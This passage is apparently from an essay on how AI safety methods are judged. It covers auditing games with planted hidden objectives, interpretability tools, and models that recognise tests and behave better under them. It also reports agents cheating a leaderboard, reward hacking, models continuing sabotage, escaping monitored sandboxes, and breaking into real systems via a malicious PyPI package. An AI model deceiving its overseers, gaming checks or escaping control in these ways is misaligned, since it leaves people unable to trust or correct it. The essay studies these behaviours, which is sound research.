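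The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of 4 points, the best score would, on average, be more than 10 points too high. Some agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating the team confirmed.

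Finally, the contest used the visible benchmark score. The agents were better at raising that agreed score, but this is weaker evidence about who would find the safer method as judged by a criterion that neither side could see.

### Why a wider range of ideas didn't help

The agents soon came to resemble each other. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking 95 per cent used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. The team sorted the methods for each failure into families and measured their variety by Shannon entropy:

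H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family i. H is 0 if they all belong to one family, and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. Across the ten failures, H stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while the scores kept rising, so the team concluded that the variety of ideas did not correlate with performance.

That comparison alone is weak evidence against transient diversity. Scores reached about 80 per cent of their final level in the first quarter of a run, when the search was slightly broader than later on. Also, a best-so-far score can only rise or stay level, whatever happens to variety.

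A more informative experiment, on jailbreaks, compared three kinds of group, with seven runs of each. Some groups started without a human idea, some shared one, and some gave each of their five agents a different one. The groups with five ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for those sharing an idea, but lost the advantage within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds were near 0.4 bits, roughly equivalent to 92 per cent of recent methods coming from one family and the rest from another. The groups without human ideas finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

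A varied start didn't help, but no group stayed varied for long, so the experiment doesn't show what lasting variety would have done. Zollman's networks preserved diversity by limiting what researchers saw of each other's results, whereas these agents all read the same leaderboard. When the team removed the agents' shared forum in a test on sycophancy, their best score dropped from 23 to 17 per cent. That is the opposite of the less-is-more effect, but it rests on one run with the forum and one without, and scores from repeated runs differed by more than these two did.

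Variety in the benchmarks appears to have mattered more than variety in the ideas. Agents with similar ideas found methods that worked on hidden tests when they had to improve several benchmarks at once, but mostly failed to when they had only one. However, the agents didn't choose the benchmarks, and they all accepted them. The result therefore applies to a community that agrees on what counts as success, and leaves open whether using several benchmarks would help a community that disagrees about it.

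### One method, opposite verdicts

Other experiments have found larger disagreements. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give similar answers when a question is rephrased or asked again. Developers like these methods because they need few or no human-written answers. The two researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, applied the methods to open models they had first trained to misbehave in one of four ways.

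The methods reduced reward hacking in 63 per cent of runs, but they reduced sycophancy in only 25 per cent and usually made it worse. One method, which makes the model's internal activity similar for two versions of a prompt, lowered the reward hacking rate by 55 percentage points and raised the sycophancy rate by 19. Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency strengthens sycophancy because sycophantic answers all follow much the same pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the ways a model hacks rewards vary between prompts.

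These figures compare one method across models with different faults. The pair also scored the same trained models on StrongREJECT, a test of how readily a model helps with harmful requests, and the scores got worse in 489 of 494 runs. Nearly all the runs that reduced a model's original fault must therefore have made it more likely to help with such requests. The models started at 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, so their scores had almost no room to improve, but the rise to an average of 0.113 is too large to dismiss.

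The result also depended on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 20 points in Llama models trained only to predict text, but had almost no effect on versions also trained to follow instructions. Two teams could therefore use the same method and criterion but report different results because they started from different models.

Changing the wording of a test can reverse the verdict on a training method. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training the model on harmless examples afterwards, and telling it during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. With any of the three, a model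 could look safe on standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training data.

When a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions, but the rate was 22 per cent when it was asked to write its answers inside a line of Python code. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code also brought the rate on standard questions close to zero, and the rate with the Python format was only 0.4 per cent. The two remedies scored almost the same on the standard questions, although mixing in harmless data left far more misbehaviour than training on it afterwards.

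Dubiński and colleagues also describe a similar result from Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, which used a more realistic training process. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned more broadly. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment in chat tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have concluded that the training worked. But up to 70 per cent of the misalignment remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

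In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, met a different difficulty, which was how to interpret a good result on a single criterion. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, it did so less often in their tests. But it also showed signs of recognising the tests, so it was hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside them.

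The table collects the clearest cases in which the verdict depends on the criterion.

| Method | Team | More favourable result | Less favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method from agents who saw one prompt-injection benchmark | Chen and colleagues | Closes 71% of the gap on that benchmark | Closes −12% and 2% on two related ones |
| Surprising method for sycophancy | Chen and colleagues | Beats the ordinary method on benchmarks | Does worse than it in audits |
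| Training for similar internal activity | Africa and Mani | Reward hacking falls by 55 points | Sycophancy rises by 19 points |
| Mixing harmless examples with insecure code | Dubiński and colleagues | Under 0.4% misaligned on standard questions | 22% with a Python format |
| Safety training after reward hacking | Anthropic, as Dubiński and colleagues report | No misalignment left in chat tests | Up to 70% left in some agent tests |

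These cases don't show how often criteria disagree in general, because researchers are more likely to write about a disagreement if it is striking. None of the teams scored its methods by what an interpretability tool found inside the model, so the experiments compare Ana's criterion with Ben's and leave out Carla's.

### When agreement comes from the tests

Larger samples exist for the related question of whether different tests rank finished AI models alike. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning mostly ranked the models in a similar order, but safety benchmarks often didn't, even when they were supposed to measure the same thing. Some pairs of refusal or bias tests produced rankings that were unrelated or even partly reversed.

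Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge predicted their agreement better than whether they covered the same subject. This is a reason for caution about the agreement between benchmarks and Petri audits in the study of automated researchers, since the audits and some of the benchmarks use a judge model. A method that makes answers sound more careful might raise scores on both the audits and those benchmarks without making the model much safer.

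Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three safety benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B carried out less of the harmful tasks than any other model, but when it had to judge records of other agents' work, it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless ones as harmless. The team points out that the benchmarks test different behaviour, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Two tests of compliance with harmful requests did agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 after the team allowed for differences in general knowledge. (A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.)

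Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. Two of the benchmarks appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The comparison of leaderboard places with audit scores used only four methods for each failure, so its exact pattern deserves little weight.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, by contrast, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models which did well on one kind of alignment tended to do well on most others, with self-preservation as the main exception. One judge model scored everything, which may have made the results look more uniform, although its scores matched those of human raters well on a sample of 50. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that one training method will improve every kind of alignment, because companies that work hard on honesty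 probably also work hard on refusals, using different methods for each.

More tests help only if they fail in different ways. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that further benchmarks of the existing kind add more evidence without raising its level. Suppose a safe model passes a benchmark 95 per cent of the time, an unsafe one passes it 30 per cent of the time, and an audit has the same pass rates. If Ana starts from even odds, a pass on the benchmark alone raises her confidence that a model is safe to 76 per cent. If the two tests' errors are independent, a pass on both raises it to 91 per cent. But if unsafe models that pass the benchmark also pass the audit 90 per cent of the time, a pass on both raises it only to 77 per cent.

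Ana would see the same two passes in either case. To tell which case she is in, she would need to know how often both tests pass the same unsafe models, and she can't learn that from the scores unless she already knows which models are unsafe.

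## Tests on models with a known, planted flaw

Researchers can know which models are unsafe if they make them unsafe themselves. In an auditing game, they train a flaw into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is, and count how many find it. They call the flawed model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can tell whether each attempt succeeded, so the observable-payoff assumption comes close to holding.

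Auditing games score methods for finding flaws, not methods for removing them, but they could help settle disagreements about both. Ben guessed that an unsafe model gets a clean audit 20 per cent of the time, and Carla guessed 90 per cent. With enough models with planted flaws, they could measure the rate instead.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a game in which four teams investigated a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted flaw. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues explain how its developers planted the flaw in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The developers trained the model on invented documents about a study, supposedly from Oxford, of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52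 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. The model also acted on biases it had not been trained to act on, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

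Three of the four teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three worked out its aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. The successful teams provoked odd behaviour, searched the data and read the internals with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks down the long lists of numbers inside a model into features that people can label, such as "chocolate in recipes".

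The game can't show which of these methods mattered most, because the losing team had neither the internals nor the data. The data alone may have been enough, since Marks says an auditor who finds one of the invented documents immediately understands most of what is going on. He also estimates that building the model took 8 to 12 months of one person's work, though he thought he could build a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. A human team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

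### Agents as investigators

AI agents can play the same game many times from the same starting point, so researchers can measure how changing the agents' tools affects their success rate. The investigating agent in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fix on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data mattered most. Anthropic warns that these rates may not be representative, because it developed and tested the agent on the same game.

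Later evidence suggests that the model's internals contributed less than they first appeared to. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents in that study succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the flawed model's own data, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The autoencoder may have been a roundabout way of searching the data. Such a search would be little use against a natural flaw, which doesn't come with documents describing it.

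Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that doesn't depend on such documents, which they call a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns a list of numbers h from inside the model into a written description, and a second copy turns the description back into a list of numbers ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance

‖h − ĥ‖²

small, so the description has to carry information about h. The team trained the tool on ordinary text that never mentioned the invented study. Agents that used it could still identify the hidden aim, without any access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained only on ordinary text didn't help them.

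This is good evidence that reading a model's internals can uncover an aim it hides, though the evidence comes from one model. The tool started out as a copy of that model, so it already had some knowledge of the invented study. Its descriptions often contain false details, and versions that read a later stage of the model's processing did not mention reward models. When agents could search just the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they found the answer almost at once and the new tool did not help.

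Planting a flaw fixes the right answer, but someone still has to decide how much evidence an investigator needs to get credit for finding it. The team thought that the grader from the earlier study gave too little credit to agents that had established the model's aim from its internals rather than its training data. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader until its grades agreed with theirs, and then used it for every run. The change seems reasonable, but Ben might not have made it.

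### Reading internals compared with asking questions

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale. They trained versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each flaw in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all. Models trained on documents confessed on about half of the test prompts before this last step, and on about 2 per cent after the stronger method.

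An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses per run. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best additional tools only query the model. In the most successful, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the model continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This raised success to 58.0 per cent. A similar tool that makes the model write a user's message reached 53.2 per cent, and one that sets the first words of the model's answer reached 51.6 per cent. Without the helper model, none of the three did better than chat.

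The five tools that read or alter internals did worse than this, and their effect depended on how the team had trained the models.

| Flaw planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of tools that use internals, compared with chat | Query-only tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points | Text completion succeeds in 86.6% of runs |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points | Text completion succeeds in 82.6% of runs |
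| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none | Modest gains |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points | At most +2.1 points |

Extra evidence could lower the success rate because the agent followed false leads. One tool, which pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent because models often confessed to faults they didn't have. In other cases the agent misread good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming-contest problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. In terms of the update rule, the agents had seen y without knowing φ.

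Sparse autoencoders did help with a model that opposed AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. But two query-only tools each reached 15, and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internals, reached 14.

These results count against using internals as the main success criterion, but not decisively. Text completion probably had an advantage on models that learned their flaw from documents, because it resembles the way they were trained. *Pando* (2026) objects that benchmarks like this one don't limit how many questions an investigator may ask, so she can often get hidden information by asking the model, which makes it hard to tell what internals add. Greenblatt's worry about test models is another reason for doubt, since he expects more capable models to keep secrets better. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a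 2025 game in which querying models was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

Carla also wants to use internals for an easier job than the agents had. She knows she is looking for dishonesty and wants to check whether training has removed it. The agents had to work out what to look for, which Marks says can be almost all of the work in an audit. None of these games tests whether a probe can distinguish a model that training has fixed from one that has only learned to hide its flaw better.

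### What the games say about clean audits

Ben and Carla can use the success rates to make a first estimate of how often a flawed model passes. Suppose somebody can check each of the agent's guesses, an audit counts as clean if no guess is confirmed, and a sound model always gets a clean audit. With the text completion tool, models that learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confession pass 13 per cent of the time, close to Ben's 20 per cent. Models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training pass 78 per cent of the time, averaged over all the tools, closer to Carla's 90 per cent.

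If Ben starts at even odds, a clean audit should therefore raise his confidence that a model is sound to 88 per cent in the first case and only 56 per cent in the second. He and Carla could each point to planted-flaw models that support their view, but they would still have to agree on which kind is more like the model they are worried about.

The assumption that sound models always pass also needs checking. All the models in AuditBench have flaws, so its success rates don't show how often an investigator would accuse a sound model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested sound models as well as flawed ones in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the test covered only five models, and the team had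 not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### Whether sparse autoencoders beat simple tools

Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in tests outside auditing games. A sparse autoencoder approximates a list of numbers x from inside a model as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction the tool has learned, and most of the z's are zero for any given x. Researchers label a direction, for example as "deception", by looking at the texts for which its z is large.

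*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared simple classifiers that use these features with classifiers that use the model's raw numbers, and found no consistent advantage for the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite two more 2025 studies in which sparse autoencoders underperformed on practical tasks, and offer a possible reason. They made artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared far more often than others, and trained four autoencoder designs on it. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, which would normally look like a good result. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

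Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so on such models the team compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts held at or near their random starting values. These versions scored almost as well on the standard measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well people or models can interpret the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out single concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model.

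The comparison is a little weaker as evidence against sparse autoencoders than it sounds, because in one version directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, and in the others the tool could still learn the parts that the team hadn't fixed. The result shows that high scores on these measures are weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the features a model really uses, but it doesn't show that every label is wrong. A developer who wants to rely on the "deception" direction would still have to validate it separately, for instance by checking how often it is active in honest text.

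### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

All of these games rest on the assumption that a tool that finds planted flaws will also find natural ones. Developers usually plant a flaw by giving a finished model a short period of extra training on one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces. Natural flaws arise during months of training on many subjects.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up. They planted each quirk in small models by seven methods, producing 61 models in all. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained 96 "students", which learned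 a quirk by imitating the answers of another model that had it.

Activation oracles led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the models trained directly and 16.3 per cent in the students. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the most realistic of the seven methods, which works the quirk into a stage of the model's original training. The methods that made flaws easiest to read varied with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data is a common way to make a planted flaw more realistic, but in eight comparisons it made the quirk harder to read in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

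These models have only about a billion parameters, and a taste for Italian food may leave different traces from an intention to deceive. But the study shows that two models can behave the same way while one is several times easier to interpret than the other. A tool's success rate on one set of planted flaws is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another set, let alone on natural flaws.

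Developers may not have planted the flaw they think they have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its flaw on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more than 20 percentage points more often than the original model. Seven of the 13 passed. The result may depend on the prompts as well as the models, because Sheshadri and colleagues used their own scenarios and found that all 56 of their Llama models showed their flaws more often than the original model. Still, an investigator who finds no flaw in one of the six models that failed may be right.

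*How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a planted-flaw model should remain as capable as the original, because studying a damaged model is a poor way to learn how capable, naturally trained models work. Marks admits that the model from the 2025 game was less coherent and generally weirder than a realistic model, for reasons unrelated to its hidden aim.

Sheshadri and colleagues reply that nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future ones, so researchers should test each tool on models trained in many ways. Szablewski and colleagues agree and suggest including student models, which take few resources to make and are hard to interpret. Testing this way exposes a tool that relies on the quirks of one training method, but not one that relies on something all planted flaws have in common.

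### Tests on flaws that nobody planted

When Marks proposed auditing success as a metric, he also suggested testing tools on faults that users had found in released models. An auditor might investigate the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, or Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on programming tasks. These tests also have a known answer, but he pointed out that they can't easily show whether an audit has found everything. Since people found these faults by observing the models' behaviour, the tests leave out flaws that don't show there, which are the ones Carla most wants to find by examining internals.

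In *Would this change your answer?*, a study that Marks supervised, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on thousands of odd behaviours that arose naturally in released models. In one case, the open model Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly, and when the team's agent changed them to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. Each such experiment gives a known answer to a question about cause, even though nobody planted the behaviour.

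The team then showed an AI model, the predictor, a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would make a large difference to the target model's behaviour. In some versions, the predictor could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it did not change when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

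Karvonen and colleagues think planted flaws are easier to find because they often show up inside the model as a subject unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in the middle of an omelette recipe. An investigator only has to notice what doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the conversation. The tools' output included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder included the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that made a difference.

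The team acknowledges that the test has limits. Anyone who can query the model can answer these questions by changing the prompt and seeing what happens, without examining the model's internals. The tools might do better at revealing something that no change of prompt can check, such as an unspoken suspicion of being tested. But nobody can confirm what the tools report in such cases, and their failure on questions with known answers is a reason to trust them less there.

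Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case that favours their tool. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from very slight cues, that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to find training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. Karvonen and colleagues respond that in every published case like this, an AI model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved time, but the example doesn't show that the model's internals revealed anything its behaviour could not.

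### Weber's detectors

Physicists once had a similar argument about whether a planted signal resembled a real one. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, which should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To check their equipment, critics fed pulses of known energy into the bars, and their method of analysis detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber accepted this but maintained that his was better at detecting real waves, which might have a different form.

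The sociologist Harry Collins used the case in *Changing Order* (1985) to illustrate what he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists have to know whether there are waves to detect before they can know whether a detector works, but they need a working detector to find out. He argued that calibration does not break the circle, because it assumes that the planted pulse affects the detector in the same way as a real wave, which Weber disputed. Collins concluded that no neutral test could settle whether a detector worked.

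Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that calibration and argument had settled the dispute. The critics also analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method and still found no waves. Weber had also made mistakes. He once reported that signals from his detector matched those from another laboratory, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the recordings were actually more than four hours apart. In Franklin's view, the critics did not have to rely on the pulses alone, and their reasons together justified rejecting Weber's claim.

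Planted flaws test auditing tools as the pulses tested the bars, so Collins's point about calibration applies to them too. Weber, however, questioned the calibration to defend a detection, while critics of auditing games question it to cast doubt on the tools. When a flaw shows in behaviour, researchers can escape the regress by experiment, as Karvonen and colleagues did. When it doesn't, they would need a naturally flawed model to show that a tool works, but couldn't identify such a model without a working tool.

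Ana, Ben and Carla can use part of Franklin's answer. Each could apply all three criteria to the same models, much as Weber's critics tried his analysis on their own data. But physicists could also use general relativity to calculate how a wave of a given shape would move a bar. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of what a natural flaw looks like inside a model, and the evidence so far suggests that it looks different from a planted one. So someone who doubts that success on planted flaws will carry over to natural ones has a better case than Weber had.

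## What the record of frontier models shows

Since planted flaws may not resemble natural ones, people also look at how frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, have behaved. Ben judges a method by this record and counts it as successful if nobody has caught the model misbehaving. But a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests.

### What twenty clean tests are worth

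Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise and never in those it does, while an aligned model never misbehaves. If the misaligned model recognises no tests, it has an 80 per cent chance of passing each one and a 1.2 per cent chance of passing twenty in a row. An aligned model would pass all twenty, so twenty clean tests favour alignment by 87 to 1.

If the misaligned model recognises 96 per cent of tests, it misbehaves in a fifth of the remaining 4 per cent, or 0.8 per cent of all tests. It then passes all twenty 85 per cent of the time, and the same clean record favours alignment by only 1.2 to 1. In general, if a misaligned model misbehaves at a rate m when nothing holds it back, and hides this in a share q of tests, then n clean tests favour alignment by a factor of

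1 / (1 − m(1 − q))ⁿ

The table shows what this means for Ben if he starts at even odds and m is 20 per cent.

| Share of tests in which a misaligned model hides | Chance that it passes all 20 | Factor in favour of alignment | Ben's confidence after 20 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 87 | 99% |
| 50% | 12% | 8.2 | 89% |
| 80% | 44% | 2.3 | 69% |
| 96% | 85% | 1.2 | 54% |

The calculation treats the tests as independent. If they are, Ben can make up for a 96 per cent recognition rate by running about 556 tests instead of 20. But a model that recognises one test in a set will probably recognise the others, because the same people wrote them. If it has a 96 per cent chance of recognising the whole set and a 4 per cent chance of recognising none, no number of clean tests can favour alignment by more than 1.04 to 1.

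The 20 per cent figure is also a guess. If a misaligned model misbehaves in only 1 per cent of tests, twenty clean tests favour alignment by just 1.2 to 1, even if the model recognises none of them as tests. After an early round of tests found no sabotage, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it was confident of success.

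Aligned models don't behave perfectly either. If an aligned model fails 2 per cent of tests by mistake, it passes all twenty only 67 per cent of the time. A misaligned model that recognises 96 per cent of tests passes all twenty more often, so a perfect record would favour misalignment by about 1.3 to 1.

Finally, a model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. Because q counts only the tests in which suspicion stops the model from misbehaving, a model that suspects 96 per cent of tests could have a q anywhere from 0 to 96 per cent.

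### How often frontier models suspect a test

The 96 per cent figure comes from a real evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though it may have dismissed the thought in many of those cases.

Anthropic's own measure comes closer to q. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internals link its suspicion to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 scored this high in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. If all of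 those choices had been decisions to hide misbehaviour, twenty clean tests would favour alignment by about 11 to 1. But some were probably harmless, and someone who distrusts interpretability tools will also distrust this measure.

Mythos 5.2 also did well in a test of its conduct. When Anthropic ran it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, it used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

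Mythos 5.2 may have the same inclinations as Mythos 5 and hide them better. To explain the whole drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent, it would have to hide them in about 92 per cent of scenarios, which is possible given UK AISI's figure of 96 per cent. But if suspicion changes what the model does in only 43 per cent of cases, hiding could have lowered the rate to about 22 per cent at most, and something else, such as better training, would have to explain the rest of the drop. Opus 5.5 also had almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although suspicion affected fewer of its choices. The argument is rough because the figures come from different tests, but it makes a real improvement more likely.

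UK AISI tested what models can do when told to escape a simulated sandbox, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. Both rates for Mythos 5.2 are much higher than Anthropic's 3.1 per cent, but that figure measures what the model does unasked.

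The escape rate still affects how much Ben can learn from a clean record outside tests, because monitors that miss escapes also miss failures he ought to count. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may not make up for this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The previous best was about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's post, says that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

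Evaluators can try to make their tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from records of real use. In one round of such work, UK AISI found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. But when the institute gave models a sabotage attempt already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. Ben would have counted Mythos Preview as a success on the first test and a failure on the second.

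### Suppressing the suspicion

Researchers can measure how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by removing that suspicion. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looks for internal signs of the suspicion, including when the model never mentions it, and then checks whether suppressing those signs changes what the model does.

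A common way to do this is called steering. Researchers record the lists of numbers inside the model on some prompts that are obviously tests and on others that obviously aren't, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction v. During an audit they replace each internal list h with

h − αv

where α sets the strength of the intervention. If the model behaves just as well as before, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on suspecting a test.

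When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's suspicion that it was being tested, the model behaved slightly worse. In Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention raised deception by more than it had in earlier models. Some of the two models' good behaviour in tests seems to have depended on this suspicion, so ordinary audits made them look better than they were.

Steering can also disrupt a model in other ways, so researchers need to compare subtracting v with subtracting a random direction of the same size. Suppose deception rises from 1 to 4 per cent when they subtract v, and from 1 to 2 per cent when they subtract a random direction. Then only about two of the three points come from the lost suspicion. The direction v may also capture more than suspicion. For instance, obvious tests tend to be more artificial than real requests, and a model might treat people differently if it thinks they are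 fictional.

Even imperfect steering would make a clean result much more informative. If steering halved the share of tests in which a misaligned model hides, from 96 to 48 per cent, twenty clean tests would favour alignment by 9 to 1 instead of 1.2 to 1. But Ben can use steering only if he trusts Carla's method. If he doubts that researchers have found the right direction inside the model, he has no reason to give a clean audit more weight after they subtract that direction.

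cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A reader who knows only that suspicion affected a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts can't tell whether to trust the audit more or less. An innocent explanation of the effect would not solve this. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts that Anthropic saw nothing malicious in Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, much as people are on their best behaviour when they think someone cares. A developer would still need to know how the model behaves when it thinks nobody does.

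### When a model takes the real world for a test

In several of the most serious incidents of 2026, models attacked real targets while maintaining that they were in a simulation. These incidents do not fit the assumption so far that a model behaves better if it suspects a test.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that in tests before release the model behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than other developers' models, but also notes some reckless actions. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access during hacking exercises, but a configuration error had left them online. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python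 software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

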